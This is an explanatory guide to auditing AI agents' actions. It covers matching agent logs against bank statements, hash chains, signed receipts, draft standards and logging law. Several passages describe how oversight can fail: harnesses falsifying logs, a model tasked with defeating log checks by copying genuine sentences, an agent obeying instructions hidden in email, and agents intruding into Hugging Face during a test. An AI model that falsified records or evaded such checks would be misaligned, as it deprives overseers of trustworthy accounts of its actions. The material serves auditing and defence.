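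A blank request works particularly well for auditing agents. If the auditor asks the foundry "Did you receive $18,400 on 3 March?", whoever replies, possibly an agent that answers the foundry's mail, can say yes without checking. Somebody has to consult the ledger if the auditor instead asks for a list of every payment the foundry received from the company in March, and that list might include a transfer the auditor did not know about.

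Writing to suppliers about all 12,000 payments would be impractical, so the auditor has to rely mainly on direct access to the bank's system. The FRC's warning about completeness applies to this access, because a software interface might return only settled payments or stop after a fixed number of results. The auditor can test the list by checking that the opening balance plus all credits minus all debits equals the closing balance the bank reports. If the interface omitted the $9,750 debit of 11 March, the calculated balance would be $9,750 too high, unless the interface had also omitted credits of the same total.

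The same treatment of non-replies applies here. If the foundry doesn't reply, the auditor has learned nothing about whether the payment complied. She can then check the bank's system, the invoice in the mail gateway's records and the warehouse's note that the castings arrived. If those don't show whether the payment complied, the finding is undecidable.

She should not accept weaker evidence just because it is convenient. ICAEW's *External confirmations in an ISA audit*, guidance from a professional body for accountants in England and Wales, notes that auditors may face a challenge if they rely on weaker evidence for something they could have confirmed directly. She would invite that challenge if she relied on a statement forwarded by the agent's operators when the bank offers direct access.

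Confirmation is less useful for questions about policy. The foundry can confirm a receipt, but it doesn't know whether the payment needed a grant. At a cloud or model provider, usually nobody knows what a particular agent did, so the auditor requests an export of automatic records instead of asking a person. She then has to find out how the provider produced the export and which filters it applied.

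### The auditor's own independence and access

An independent record has limited value if the auditor depends on the people she is auditing. She should not report to the head of the team that runs the agent, test controls she designed, or be paid a fee that depends on her verdict.

In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) compare in-house teams, outside firms and combinations of the two for companies that develop the most advanced AI models. These companies have more sensitive information to protect than a supplier list. An in-house or mixed team exposes less of it to outsiders, but may raise more doubts about independence than an outside firm. They see advantages in a mixed arrangement, in which an internal head of audit brings in outside specialists and controls how much each of them sees. Internal audit reports directly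 to the board, which gives it some distance from the managers whose work it examines. Their analysis draws on auditing standards and published research, and they did not test the arrangements in practice.

The company also needs to arrange the auditor's access to these records. A bank or model provider deals with the company as its customer and has no duty to answer an outside auditor. ISA 505 notes that some third parties respond only if the request carries management's authorisation. The company should therefore authorise each provider in advance to deal directly with the auditor, and include this right in its contracts. Zhao recommends that buyers of agents ask the vendor who writes each record and whether the buyer's auditor can obtain it. Buyers are likely to get a better answer if they ask before signing a contract rather than after an incident.

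Privacy limits what the auditor should collect. A mail gateway's log can reveal who is corresponding with a lawyer or a doctor, even without the message text. Zhao proposes that the second record hold only the fields the decision rule needs, with limits on access and retention. For the supplier payments, the auditor needs the account, amount, date and grant, but rarely the full invoice. For emails, she can use a hash to check that the file sent was the one approved, without having to open it. Gomez and colleagues also suggest tiered access, secure rooms for viewing sensitive material, and time and rate limits on retrieving it.

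But trimming too much can make an audit impossible. Zhao found that a September 2026 IETF draft on agent identity lists seven minimum fields for audit records, including the action requested but not details such as the recipient. A log with only those fields could show that the agent sent an email but not whether it went to the approved person.

How long each record is kept determines when the auditor must collect it. If the company's mail gateway kept log entries for 90 days, those from 1 January would disappear on 1 April, one day after the quarter ends. An auditor who started in mid-April would already have lost two weeks of entries. She should find the record with the shortest retention period and either collect it during the quarter or ask whoever writes it to preserve it. Payment firms cannot count on a common retention rule. Luitel (2026) notes in *Google can track exactly how your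 agent spends your money* that Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which creates records of what a user approved, does not specify how long each firm must keep them.

### A shared task identifier

Records from different firms are hard to connect because each firm uses its own reference numbers. In Luitel's example, a user tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. The retailer has a record of the order, the agent's provider has the instruction, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, yet nothing in them links the charge to the instruction.

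Luitel's remedy is a task reference, an identifier unique to one job that accompanies every request and appears in each firm's records. Kuehlewind and Birkholz propose a similar identifier. They would extend an existing method for tracing requests between web services so that it also carries the agent's identity, the person it acts for and its current permissions.

The identifier grants no permission by itself. An access token that the user approved weeks ago may still allow a purchase that today's instruction forbids. Luitel therefore wants the agent's provider to put the task reference and the limits the user approved in one signed record, which the retailer checks before completing the sale. The identifier should also be short-lived and visible only to the firms involved, because even a random number can link a person's activity across services.

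The identifier speeds up matching but doesn't show whether the records are complete. The bank usually gets it from the agent, which could omit it from a payment or reuse one from an approved task. If the auditor asked the bank only for payments with known identifiers, she would miss the ones that most need attention. She should get the full list of debits first, then use the identifiers for matching.

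A missing identifier can still make a finding impossible to decide. In Zhao's example, the log entry for one email includes neither the identifier nor a grant, and the company lost the grant log for that hour when it moved its storage. Zhao would report the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure.

### What the law requires

European law will require some companies to keep logs, but these duties mainly concern the AI system's own log. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, high-risk AI systems must allow logging throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and help monitor the system after its release and in use. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that match faces against a database. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the database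 searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

Articles 19 and 26 set how long companies must keep these logs. Article 19 applies to providers, which put a system on the market, and Article 26 to deployers, which use one. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*, by a developer of a log-signing tool, gives a six-month minimum under both. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from an association of privacy professionals, adds that deployers must keep only the logs they control. A deployer does not control a bank's statement or a recipient's files. Six months is also too short for an annual audit, since a company could delete January's entries in July if it had no other legal duty to keep them.

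These duties do not apply yet. As Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports, an amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, days before the original deadline of 2 August. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

- **2 December 2027** for stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services
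- **2 August 2028** for high-risk systems embedded in products that EU safety law regulates

Some systems already on the market have a grace period. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists August 2030 as the deadline for those intended for public authorities.

Whether an agent is high-risk depends on its use. Help Net Security's examples include agents that score credit applications, filter job applicants or triage emergency calls. An agent that only pays approved invoices is probably not in this category, so the company in the example would have to arrange its external records by contract and policy.

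Technical standards may eventually give companies more detailed guidance. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging by AI systems, was at the final-draft stage in September 2026, and its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval. Zhao wants such guidance to have companies name a second writer for each class of consequential action in every deployment, and routinely compare the two writers' records.

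US Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act in July 2026. The bill would generally require agents that act for a user under limited, revocable authority to keep real-time records of their actions. It would also direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to identify or develop standards for auditable records. Luitel points out that the bill does not expressly require evidence linking different firms' records. NIST's draft plan from February 2026 starts with agents inside organisations and leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later.

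### The payment example

Before the quarter begins, the company authorises its bank to deal with the auditor directly. It also instructs the identity and IT teams to send her their records without going through the team that runs the agent.

| Record | How she obtains it | What she uses it for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank statement | Read-only access that the bank sets up in her name | Amount, date and account credited | Does not show who approved the payment |
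| Grant log | Monthly export from the identity team | Approver, approved account, amount and time | Another team in the same company writes it |
| Mail gateway log | Monthly export from the IT team | When an invoice arrived, and from which address | Another team in the same company writes it |
| Suppliers' ledgers | Blank requests from her own address, where the other records leave a doubt | Whether the money arrived | A supplier may have an interest in the answer |

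The grant log needs the most protection, because the claim depends on it and no outside firm can confirm its contents. Monthly exports help the auditor detect grants added after the fact. If someone added a grant in April to cover a February payment, it would appear in the final log but not in the copy she received at the start of March. The exports would not expose a false grant added before the month's copy went out. To reduce that risk, she also asks the identity team for a list of everyone who could create or change grants during the quarter, and checks that nobody who runs the agent is on it.

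## What signed logs and receipts prove

The auditor will compare the agent log with the bank statement, so she needs to know whether anyone changed the log after the harness wrote it. Several developers offer software that links log entries so that later changes show up, and many of these tools also sign the entries. The tools' developers wrote most of the literature on them, largely as preprints and draft standards, so few of the claims have been independently tested.

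### How a hash chain works

In a hash chain, each log entry stores the hash, or fingerprint, of the entry before it. Suppose the harness had logged these three payments in March. The hashes are invented and shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Content | Stored hash of previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 March, $18,400 | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | 11 March, $9,750 | 7c1e | b39a |
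| 3 | 12 March, $6,200 | b39a | 05d4 |

Each entry stores the previous entry's hash, and its own hash covers both that value and its content. To check the chain, the auditor recomputes the hash of entry 1 and compares it with the value stored in entry 2, then does the same for entries 2 and 3. If someone has changed $9,750 to $975 in entry 2, that entry now has a different hash, say e81f. Entry 3 still stores the original hash, b39a, so the check fails there.

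But someone who holds the whole log can rebuild it. They delete entry 2, write 7c1e into the payment of 12 March as its previous hash, and compute a new hash for that payment, say 9a60. The result is a valid log of two entries with no trace of the $9,750. In a longer log, a short program can recompute the hashes of all the later entries.

The final entry is even easier to change because no later entry stores its hash. *Agent Flight Recorder*, a preprint by Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), describes a recorder they built. They edited and deleted events at ten positions in a synthetic log of 10,000 events. The hash chain alone exposed the changes at every position except the last event. This result overstates the chain's protection because the simulated attacker did not recompute the later hashes.

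Digital signatures stop some of these changes. The signer uses a private key to sign each entry, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An intruder who obtains the log but not the private key cannot sign a rebuilt version. But if the harness holds the key, whoever controls the harness can sign a rebuilt log.

The auditor also needs to get the public key from somewhere other than the log. *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Sahu, 2026) proposes a format in which every entry includes the signer's public key. Sahu warns that a forger could include their own key, so the verifier must compare the key in the entry with a copy obtained separately.

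### What an outside witness adds

The company can protect the chain against rebuilding by regularly giving an outsider a checkpoint. Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, an article about an open-source logging tool, describes a witness that stores the number of entries and the latest hash. In the example, the harness sends "3 entries, 05d4" on the evening of 12 March. If someone later removes the $9,750 payment, the rebuilt log has two entries and ends in 9a60, so neither value matches. If the log has grown by the time the auditor receives it, she recomputes the hash of the third entry and compares it with the checkpoint.

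The company must not be able to change the witness's copy of the checkpoint. Farley (2026) points out in a draft standard, *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control*, that whoever deletes the receipts can also delete a checkpoint stored beside them. The auditor could act as the witness by collecting a checkpoint every night.

A witness can't detect a payment that the harness never logged, and the company can still drop an entry before the next checkpoint. More frequent checkpoints shorten that window. Bindschaedler and colleagues publish a hash for each batch of events on a public blockchain, where the operator cannot replace it. For an agent that produces one event per second, batches of 100 leave a window of 100 seconds. They project that batches of 100 would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost network, and batches of ten about $23. Nightly checkpoints would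 leave up to a day's payments exposed, or about 130 for the agent in the example.

### Inclusion and consistency proofs

Checking a plain chain from the start requires all its entries. Many public logs instead use a Merkle tree, which allows much shorter proofs. Software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains. For four entries with hashes A, B, C and D:

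AB = H(A, B)  
CD = H(C, D)  
root = H(AB, CD)

An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log. In a log of four entries with hashes A, B, C and D, A and B are hashed together to give AB, C and D to give CD, and AB and CD to give the root, which a witness holds. To prove that the second entry is in the log, the log's operator gives the auditor A and CD. The auditor computes B from the entry itself, then uses A to compute AB and CD to compute the root. If her result matches the witness's root, the entry was in the log. She doesn't need to see the other three entries. In a log of 12,000 entries, the proof needs at most 14 hashes.

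A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries since an earlier checkpoint. Suppose the log had four entries at that checkpoint and two more arrive, with a combined hash of EF. The new root is H(old root, EF). The operator supplies EF, and the auditor hashes it with the old root from the witness. If the result matches the new root, the first four entries are unchanged and in the same order. Proofs for other log sizes may need a few more hashes.

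Neither proof shows that the auditor received every relevant entry. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) describes a log operator who returns only ten of twenty receipts, and all ten pass every check.

An operator could also keep two versions of a log and show them to different readers. When Bindschaedler and colleagues created such forks at ten positions, their recorder detected none from the log alone, but comparing the forks with the hashes on the blockchain revealed all ten.

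### Who signs the record

The strength of a signed record depends largely on who signs it. There are three main candidates.

| Signer | What it can record | What it misses | Who could falsify the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | The call it sent and the reply it received | Actions that bypass the harness | The agent system |
| Gateway run by the agent's operator | The call that passed through and the policy decision | Calls that take another route | The agent system, since the operator controls the gateway |
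| Service that receives the call | The request as it arrived and what the service did with it | Calls to other services | The service |

A gateway protects better than the harness if the agent itself is the problem. An agent that follows instructions hidden in an email may be able to alter files on its own machine but not on the gateway. The gateway protects much less against an operator who wants to hide something.

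*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a draft logging standard, blurs this distinction. Sharif counts a gateway as an independent recorder if it is a separate component from the agent, reasoning that it has no incentive to omit or alter records. But the people who run the gateway may have one. In Sharif's worked example, a £500 transfer, the same fictional company owns both the agent and the gateway. The auditor should therefore ask who can change the gateway's records, as with any other source.

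The auditor also needs to know when the gateway signs. Farley warns that an "allow" receipt shows only that a policy permitted the action. If the gateway signs before forwarding a payment order, the bank might still reject it, so the auditor needs a second record, made afterwards, to prove the payment.

Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest using secure hardware to prove that a gateway is running a published, unmodified program. An outsider could then check the program without relying on the operator's word. They expect this to make the gateway harder to bypass, but have not built it.

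### Receipts signed by the receiving service

Figuera proposes that the service receiving an agent's call should sign the receipt. The preprint describes Sello, a protocol that Figuera also develops. If the bank in the example used Sello, a payment would work like this:

1. The company creates a pair of encryption keys. The authorization server puts the public key in the token that gives the agent access to the bank, and signs the token so that the agent cannot substitute another key.
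2. The agent sends the payment order with the token. The bank checks the token, then carries out or refuses the order.
3. The bank writes a receipt, encrypts it with the company's public key, and signs the encrypted receipt with its own private key.
4. The bank submits the receipt to a public transparency log, a Merkle tree that accepts additions but no changes. Outside witnesses co-sign its roots.
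5. To review the agent's actions, the company searches the log for the hash of the token. It checks each receipt's inclusion proof and signature, then decrypts the receipt.

The receipt contains an agent identifier, the type of action, hashes of the input and output, the result and the time. The amount and account are not required fields. If the agent log contains the payment order, the auditor can hash that order and compare the result with the input hash in the receipt. If the order is missing, the receipt shows that the agent made a call, but the auditor can't read the amount from the receipt unless the bank included it in an optional field.

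Only the holder of the company's private key can decrypt the receipt, but anyone can see which service signed it and the hash of the token. Figuera designed this for a company that distrusts the operator of its agent. It is less convenient when an auditor is checking the company itself, because the auditor needs the company to decrypt the receipts and supply a full list of tokens. Figuera suggests also encrypting receipts for a regulator, which would work for an auditor too, but has not implemented this.

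Computing time should not be a barrier to using receipts. On Figuera's laptop, creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28, excluding the time needed to reach a public log.

Figuera acknowledges several weaknesses. An agent that uses no participating services generates no receipts, so an empty log looks the same whether the agent was idle or acting elsewhere. Some services could reveal gaps by issuing receipts at regular intervals even when the agent makes no calls, but the operator could block these too. Existing receipts can also be hard to find. Rekor, the public log that Sello uses, may not support searches by token hash. An owner could download the whole log and search it, but Sello's first version does not guarantee complete results.

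A service could also collude with the operator and sign a receipt for an action that never happened. Figuera recommends comparing receipts from several services involved in the same action, but admits that this guarantees nothing. Kuehlewind and Birkholz likewise have no solution for a service that refuses to record what it received.

The largest obstacle is adoption, which Figuera put at zero in May 2026. Services have little reason to issue receipts for someone else's agent. Regulators could require receipts, payment firms could make settlement depend on them, or customers could pay more for services that provide them. Figuera found none of these pressures at the time.

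Figuera compares Sello with seven other systems and concludes that the receiving service does not sign in any of them. This comparison deserves some caution because Figuera also says that in Signet, one of the seven, the tool server signs its responses with its own key.

The auditor doesn't need these receipts for supplier payments, because the bank statement is already a record made by the receiving service and includes the amount. Receipts would be more useful for services that don't give customers a statement, such as booking sites.

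### What the IETF drafts require

Several people have proposed standard formats for agent records through the IETF as Internet-Drafts, which nobody is required to follow. Each draft is marked as work in progress and expires after at most six months unless renewed. The IETF's page for an earlier version of Farley's draft lists it as an individual submission with no publication route. Farley and Sharif both work for companies in this market.

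*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a format for recording the whole conversation, including tool calls and any visible model reasoning. The other three formats record individual actions or decisions. The draft's expiry date was 29 August 2026.

| Draft | Required content | Protection against later changes | Payment details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharif | Twelve fields, including agent, session, time, action type, outcome, and whether the record came before or after the action | Hash chain; signatures optional | Hash of the tool call's parameters |
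| Sahu | Action identifier and type, details, success or failure, time, public key | Hash chain and signatures | Left to the company; Sahu advises hashes or identifiers instead of content |
| Farley, for access decisions | Receipt type, tool, decision, time, issuer | Signatures; hash chain optional | Tool arguments prohibited |
| Birkholz and colleagues | Format version, record identifier, conversation trace | Signature around the whole record | Inputs and outputs of tool calls |

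The formats for individual records omit or hash details mainly to protect privacy, because companies may keep the records for years and share them with outsiders. This limits their use in a payment audit. Farley also defines a spending receipt that contains the amount and currency but omits the agent's identity and has no field for the payee's account. An auditor with only that receipt could not tell whether the money went to the approved account.

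Sharif's rules on timing are more helpful. For high-risk systems, they require the software to write one record of the authorisation before a payment and another of the result afterwards. A single record made afterwards couldn't show that anyone checked the payment beforehand. The auditor still has to verify the times because, as Sahu notes, a timestamp is only the signer's clock reading. A token from an outside timestamping service can show that a record existed by a certain time.

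Kuehlewind and Birkholz would also record every change in an agent's permissions. An auditor could then work out what the agent was allowed to do when it made a payment, even if someone withdrew the permission later.

Some drafts link their fields to legal requirements. *Compliance Profile of Signed Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Gomes Marques, 2026) does this for the EU AI Act, EU rules on digital resilience in finance, and US guidance on AI risk. Following such a draft does not establish compliance, and the law can change after the draft is published. Sharif's draft of 19 August still gives August 2026 as the start of the EU logging duties, although the July amendment had already postponed them.

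### Integrity is not completeness

Brian Kuan, who wrote halo-record, told Help Net Security that vendors adopt tamper-evident logs "because it closes deals". When a customer asks what an agent did with the customer's data, the answer is often only the vendor's description. With a hash-chained log, the customer can check for later changes without an account or the vendor's permission. Kuan also says that insurers are starting to ask about such evidence, and that AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, now requires tamper-evident logging. He plans to fund halo-record by selling a witness service, so he has a commercial interest.

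These logs can also make investigations easier. Kuan writes that after the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the company found it impractical to reconstruct about 17,600 agent actions by hand and could retrieve only some of the agent's logs. A well-structured log is easier to search. In one of Bindschaedler and colleagues' invented incidents, a text search for a particular safety check returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search by field returned only the correct one. The comparison used a basic text log, so the advantage over a mature logging product may be smaller.

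But an unaltered log can still leave out actions, as the developers acknowledge. Sahu states that a valid chain does not support the claim that a log shows everything an agent did. Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude completeness from their recorder's goals. Under Farley's rules, a verifier with no outside checkpoint must not report a set of receipts as complete. Even with a checkpoint, the verifier can detect only the removal of entries that the checkpoint covers.

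An intact hash chain does not show that the log's entries are true. Researchers have falsified logs that still passed their own hash checks. One of Zhao's two histories of March includes an unlogged payment and the other does not. The harness writes the same log in both, so hashing or signing it cannot show which history happened.

Checkpoints could still help the auditor investigate the missing $9,750. Suppose the harness had sent her one every night, and the log she received in April matched the checkpoint from 11 March. She could then rule out a deletion after that checkpoint, but not before it.

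## Match the agent log and the external record in both directions

Before the auditor samples payments under $50,000 from the agent log, she has to test the log by matching it against the bank statement, because a sample drawn from the log can't include a payment missing from it.

She could also run this test on a sample, tracing some of the bank's debits back to the log, but she would probably miss a rare omission. In the example, 13 of the bank's 12,013 debits have no log entry. If she traced 200 random debits, she would have about an 80% chance of picking none of the 13. Software can compare two lists of this size in full, so she has no reason to sample.

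Zhao treats matching in both directions as the minimum evidence for a claim that an agent logs every external action. Each log entry needs the details that determine the action's effect, such as the payee, and an identifier that also appears in the external record. Matching cannot find an action that is missing from both records, such as a payment from an account that neither record covers.

### How to match the two lists

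Both lists must cover the same kind of item before the auditor can match them. The agent log contains tool calls, including payment orders that the bank rejected, while a bank statement shows all the money that left an account. In the example, the company pays suppliers from an account that only the agent is supposed to use, so every debit should be one of the agent's payments. The auditor takes from the log every payment that the harness recorded as sent and did not also record as rejected.

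She secures her copy of the log before she tells the agent's operators which debits she cannot find in it, because they can also see the bank statement and could add the missing entries. She also writes down her matching rules in advance so that she is not tempted to loosen them when a payment fails to match.

The software first compares entries by their common identifier. For payments, this is the bank's reference number, which is more reliable than a task identifier supplied by the agent. The software must still compare the amount and the account credited. If the log shows $975 and the bank shows $9,750 under the same reference, the auditor treats both entries as unmatched and notes that they share a reference.

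Some log entries have no reference, for example because the connection failed before the bank's reply arrived. The software falls back on matching these by amount, account and a date within two business days. A wider window would find more matches, but more of them would be wrong. With a window of a week on either side, a $5,000 payment to a supplier that receives $5,000 every week could match three different debits. The auditor accepts a fallback match only if there is exactly one candidate in the log and one in the bank's records, and she keeps a list of these matches because they are weaker evidence.

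Each entry can match only one entry in the other list. Suppose the log shows one payment of $18,400 to the foundry and the bank shows two. If the software matched the log entry to both debits, it wouldn't report the second payment as unmatched. For the same reason, the auditor doesn't delete apparent duplicates from either list before matching, although people often do this when cleaning data.

A payment may also be reversed. If a supplier has closed its account, for example, the money comes back a few days later as a credit. The auditor matches the original debit with its log entry and links the credit to both. She doesn't cancel the debit against the credit, because the agent still made the payment. If the account was unapproved, the payment broke the policy even though the money came back.

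Clocks can also be out of sync. In Zhao's invented email case, the authorization server logs an approval at 10:02:11, the agent logs the email at 10:02:14 and the mail gateway logs the delivery at 10:02:15. If the agent's clock ran ten seconds slow, its entry would read 10:02:04, and the email would seem to have gone out before anyone approved it. The auditor can estimate the error by comparing the times on entries already matched by an identifier. If the agent's clock is about ten seconds behind the gateway's on nearly all of them, she corrects for the difference. She also converts every time to one time zone. Bank statements often give only a date, so her window for payments is in days.

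The last rule is that a payment belongs to the quarter in which the bank debits it, because the agent system cannot alter the bank's date. A payment that the agent orders late on 31 March may leave the account on 1 April, so it belongs to the next quarter. The auditor already has the bank statement for the six days before and after the quarter, and she asks for the agent log for the same days. A debit of 2 January that matches an order logged on 31 December then counts towards this quarter.

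These four cases from March show the rules at work.

| Agent log | Bank statement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March, $18,400, reference 70412 | 2 March, $18,400, reference 70412 | Match on the reference |
| 12 March, $6,200, no reference | 13 March, $6,200, reference 71188, same account | Match on the fallback keys |
| No entry | 11 March, $9,750, reference 71096 | Only at the bank |
| 24 March, $2,150, two entries, one with reference 72530 | 24 March, $2,150, reference 72530 | One match, and one entry only in the log |

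Over the whole quarter, the log has 12,006 payments and the bank statement has 12,013. The software matches 12,000 payments, 11,940 on the reference and 60 on the fallback keys. That leaves 6 payments that appear only in the log and 13 that appear only at the bank. An auditor who compared only the counts would have seen a difference of 7, because the 6 offset part of the 13. Comparing total amounts can hide discrepancies in the same way.

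### The 19 unmatched payments

An unmatched payment is a reason to investigate, and many have innocent causes.

| Appears only in | Possible cause | How serious | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent log | The harness repeated an order that had timed out, and the bank ignored the second copy | Usually innocent | The bank's list of orders received |
| Agent log | The bank rejected or delayed the order after the harness had logged it | Usually innocent | The bank's rejected and pending orders |
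| Agent log | The money left a different company account | Serious if nobody allowed the agent to use it | The bank's list of the company's accounts |
| Agent log | The agent or harness recorded a payment that it never ordered | Serious | The supplier's ledger and the bank's list of orders |
| Bank statement | The bank charged a fee | Innocent | The bank's transaction code |
| Bank statement | An employee paid a supplier by hand from the agent's account | Innocent if authorised, though it breaks the rule about the account | The login that the bank recorded |
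| Bank statement | The harness crashed before it wrote the entry | An accident, but the log is incomplete | The model provider's stored calls |
| Bank statement | The agent paid by a route that the harness does not log | Serious | The login and network address that the bank recorded |
| Bank statement | Someone stole the agent's login | Serious | The same bank records |
| Bank statement | Someone deleted the log entry | Serious | Earlier checkpoints of the log |

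An altered entry can add one item to each side, as with the $975 and the $9,750. The 19 entries may therefore represent fewer than 19 payments, so the auditor first looks for pairs that share a reference or supplier.

She then investigates all 19. For the $9,750 debit of 11 March, she first asks the bank whose login authorised the order. If it was a manager's, a person made the payment and the claim about the agent does not cover it. If it was the agent's, she checks the model provider's stored calls for that day. A call for $9,750 would show that the model requested the payment and that the harness failed to keep a record of it. If the provider has no such call, the harness may have sent the order without calling the model, or someone may have copied the login. The network address the order came from may help her tell which.

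She also looks for a grant that covers the payment. If the grant log is complete and contains no such grant, a payment made by the agent broke the policy. The model provider may already have deleted its records of the agent's calls, so she may never learn why the payment is missing from the agent log. She can still tell whether it complied, as long as she knows the agent made it.

Even a few discrepancies can point to a larger problem. If the harness failed to log three payments because it loses the record whenever the bank takes more than 30 seconds to reply, it has probably lost records in other quarters too. She also keeps the 19 separate from the 12,000 payments she will sample from, because if she mixed them in, a low overall deviation rate could obscure a payment that someone had hidden. A match shows only that both records contain the same payment, so she still has to check whether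 anyone approved it.

### Tests of two-way matching

Dai and colleagues tested this kind of matching on agents that write code. Of the sixteen agent frameworks they surveyed, thirteen keep nothing that an outsider could check. The other three keep an append-only log, but only the framework writes to it, in one case adding its own checksum. The survey covers only frameworks with public source code, so it excludes products such as Claude Code. Human annotators did not recheck the survey's verdicts on outside records. They rechecked 33 verdicts on other properties and agreed with 26, one fewer than the researchers had required in advance, so the researchers drew no conclusions about those properties.

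The researchers also added a hash chain to aider, a programming harness, and made the harness falsify its log as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. All 28 logs passed their hash check.

Two AI models then read these logs, along with 14 honest ones from the same harness and tasks, and judged whether each was a faithful account of its run.

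| Logs | First model: judged unfaithful | Second model: judged unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 5 of 13 | 11 of 14 |
| Reply left out | 7 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| Sentence invented | 14 of 14 | 11 of 14 |

Neither model could distinguish logs with a missing reply from faithful ones. The first model was good at detecting invented sentences, but only when the researchers asked directly whether the log was faithful. When they asked only what had happened in the run, it repeated the invented sentence as the agent's own report in all 14 cases. The second model labeled 11 logs with an invented sentence unfaithful, but it did the same to as many faithful logs, so its detections are weak evidence that it could recognize invented sentences.

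AI readers also overestimated how much of their evidence was independent of the agent. Dai and colleagues had three models quote the passages behind their answers and label those that rested on something other than the agent's own words. The shares the models labeled this way were 18, 46 and 55 percentage points higher than those found by a mechanical check of who had written each passage. The same models usually named the fault but often missed alterations, so a convincing explanation of what went wrong does not show that the reader has noticed what is missing.

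The researchers' alternative is a second log, which they call a ledger. A process outside the harness records everything that passes between the harness and the model, each program the agent starts, and each file it changes. Software then splits the harness's log into small units, such as one tool call or one piece of text, and compares them with the ledger. One check looks for omissions, which are units in the ledger that are missing from the log. The reverse check looks for inventions or changes, which are units in the log that are missing from the ledger. Splitting the log into units takes 15 to 26 lines of code for each log format. Each format also needs a short list of exemptions for text that a harness legitimately writes itself.

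| Test | Falsified logs caught | Honest logs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The 28 false logs from aider | 28 of 28 | Not part of this test |
| Logs on which the researchers developed the rules | 98 of 115 | Not measurable, because the check could see the original |
| Logs from runs with a second vendor's model, in five formats | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 with all exemptions, 37 with those named in advance |
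| Logs from runs with a third vendor's model, with all rules fixed first | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Two further harnesses, under the same fixed rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The result of 64 out of 66 is the most convincing, because Dai and colleagues fixed every rule and exemption before those runs. The check for omissions correctly flagged 15 of the 84 unaltered logs, because SWE-agent had dropped tool calls from them. Very loose rules would also avoid false alarms, so the researchers compared 199 unaltered logs with ledgers from the wrong runs, and the reverse check flagged all of them.

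The false-alarm rate that accompanies the result of 109 out of 115 is less certain. Using only the exemptions they had named beforehand, the researchers flagged 37 of the 115 honest logs. Most were flagged for a harmless reason, because a run's last tool output never goes back to the model and so never enters that part of the ledger. The researchers had foreseen this for one log format and extended the exemption to two others after reading the logs, which cut the false alarms to one. An auditor of payments may also be tempted to add exemptions after seeing the results. She may reasonably exempt bank fees after finding several among the unmatched debits, but she should define them by the bank's transaction code. An exemption for "small payments with an obvious explanation" could remove a fraudulent one. Her report should also give the number of unmatched payments before and after any exemption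 she added late.

### What the matching missed

On the logs in five formats, the checks caught all 28 changed passages, 43 of 44 omissions and 38 of 43 inventions. Three of the five missed inventions repeated text already in the ledger. The other two were in parts of the log that the rules did not cover.

Repeated text was the main weakness when Dai and colleagues had a model try to defeat the checks. They gave it the rules, the exemptions and the ledger, and had it add one false passage to each of 50 logs in each of two rounds. In the first round, the model copied a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the log 35 times, and all 35 copies passed because the rule required only that the sentence appear somewhere in the ledger. The other 15 attempts used newly written text and failed. The researchers then changed one line so that each ledger entry could support only one log entry. The same rule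 keeps a second payment of $18,400 from sharing a log entry with the first. In the second round, the model knew about the change and used newly written text in all 50 attempts, all of which failed. The stricter rule also wrongly flagged 2 of 21 honest logs from one harness.

A harness can also give the model false results. In 14 runs, the researchers' software was set to change any failed program test into a pass before the result reached the model or the log. The record of model traffic contained the same false line as the log, so comparing the two would not have revealed the change. But the ledger also contained the test program's exit code, a number that shows whether the program succeeded. The exit code revealed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed, with no false alarms in 14 control runs. For the supplier payments, the bank statement could be used for the same check, because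 it would show no debit if the harness had falsely told the model that the bank accepted an order.

The method depends on an honest operator, because whoever runs the ledger could rewrite it. For the runs with the third vendor's model, the researchers retrieved the provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls, and every one was identical to the ledger's. This is a strong check on the record of model traffic, but they tried it with only one provider. The ledger also records each program's exit code but not its full output, so someone could change the last output of a run undetected if the exit code stayed the same.

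The tests covered five harnesses and fourteen programming tasks of at most seven minutes each, all run by one operator, so the detection rates don't apply directly to a quarter's payments. Payments should be easier to match because amounts and account numbers either agree or don't, whereas a harness may legitimately reword text. But a bank may take days to complete an order and may then reverse it, which makes matching harder.

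### The Hugging Face intrusion

Two incidents from the summer of 2026 show what happens when nobody routinely compares the two sides' records. In July, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face's systems.

The intrusion was first detected in Hugging Face's own records. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026), software that screens its security data for unusual patterns flagged the intrusion. The company could tell that an AI agent system was responsible but did not know which model the system used.

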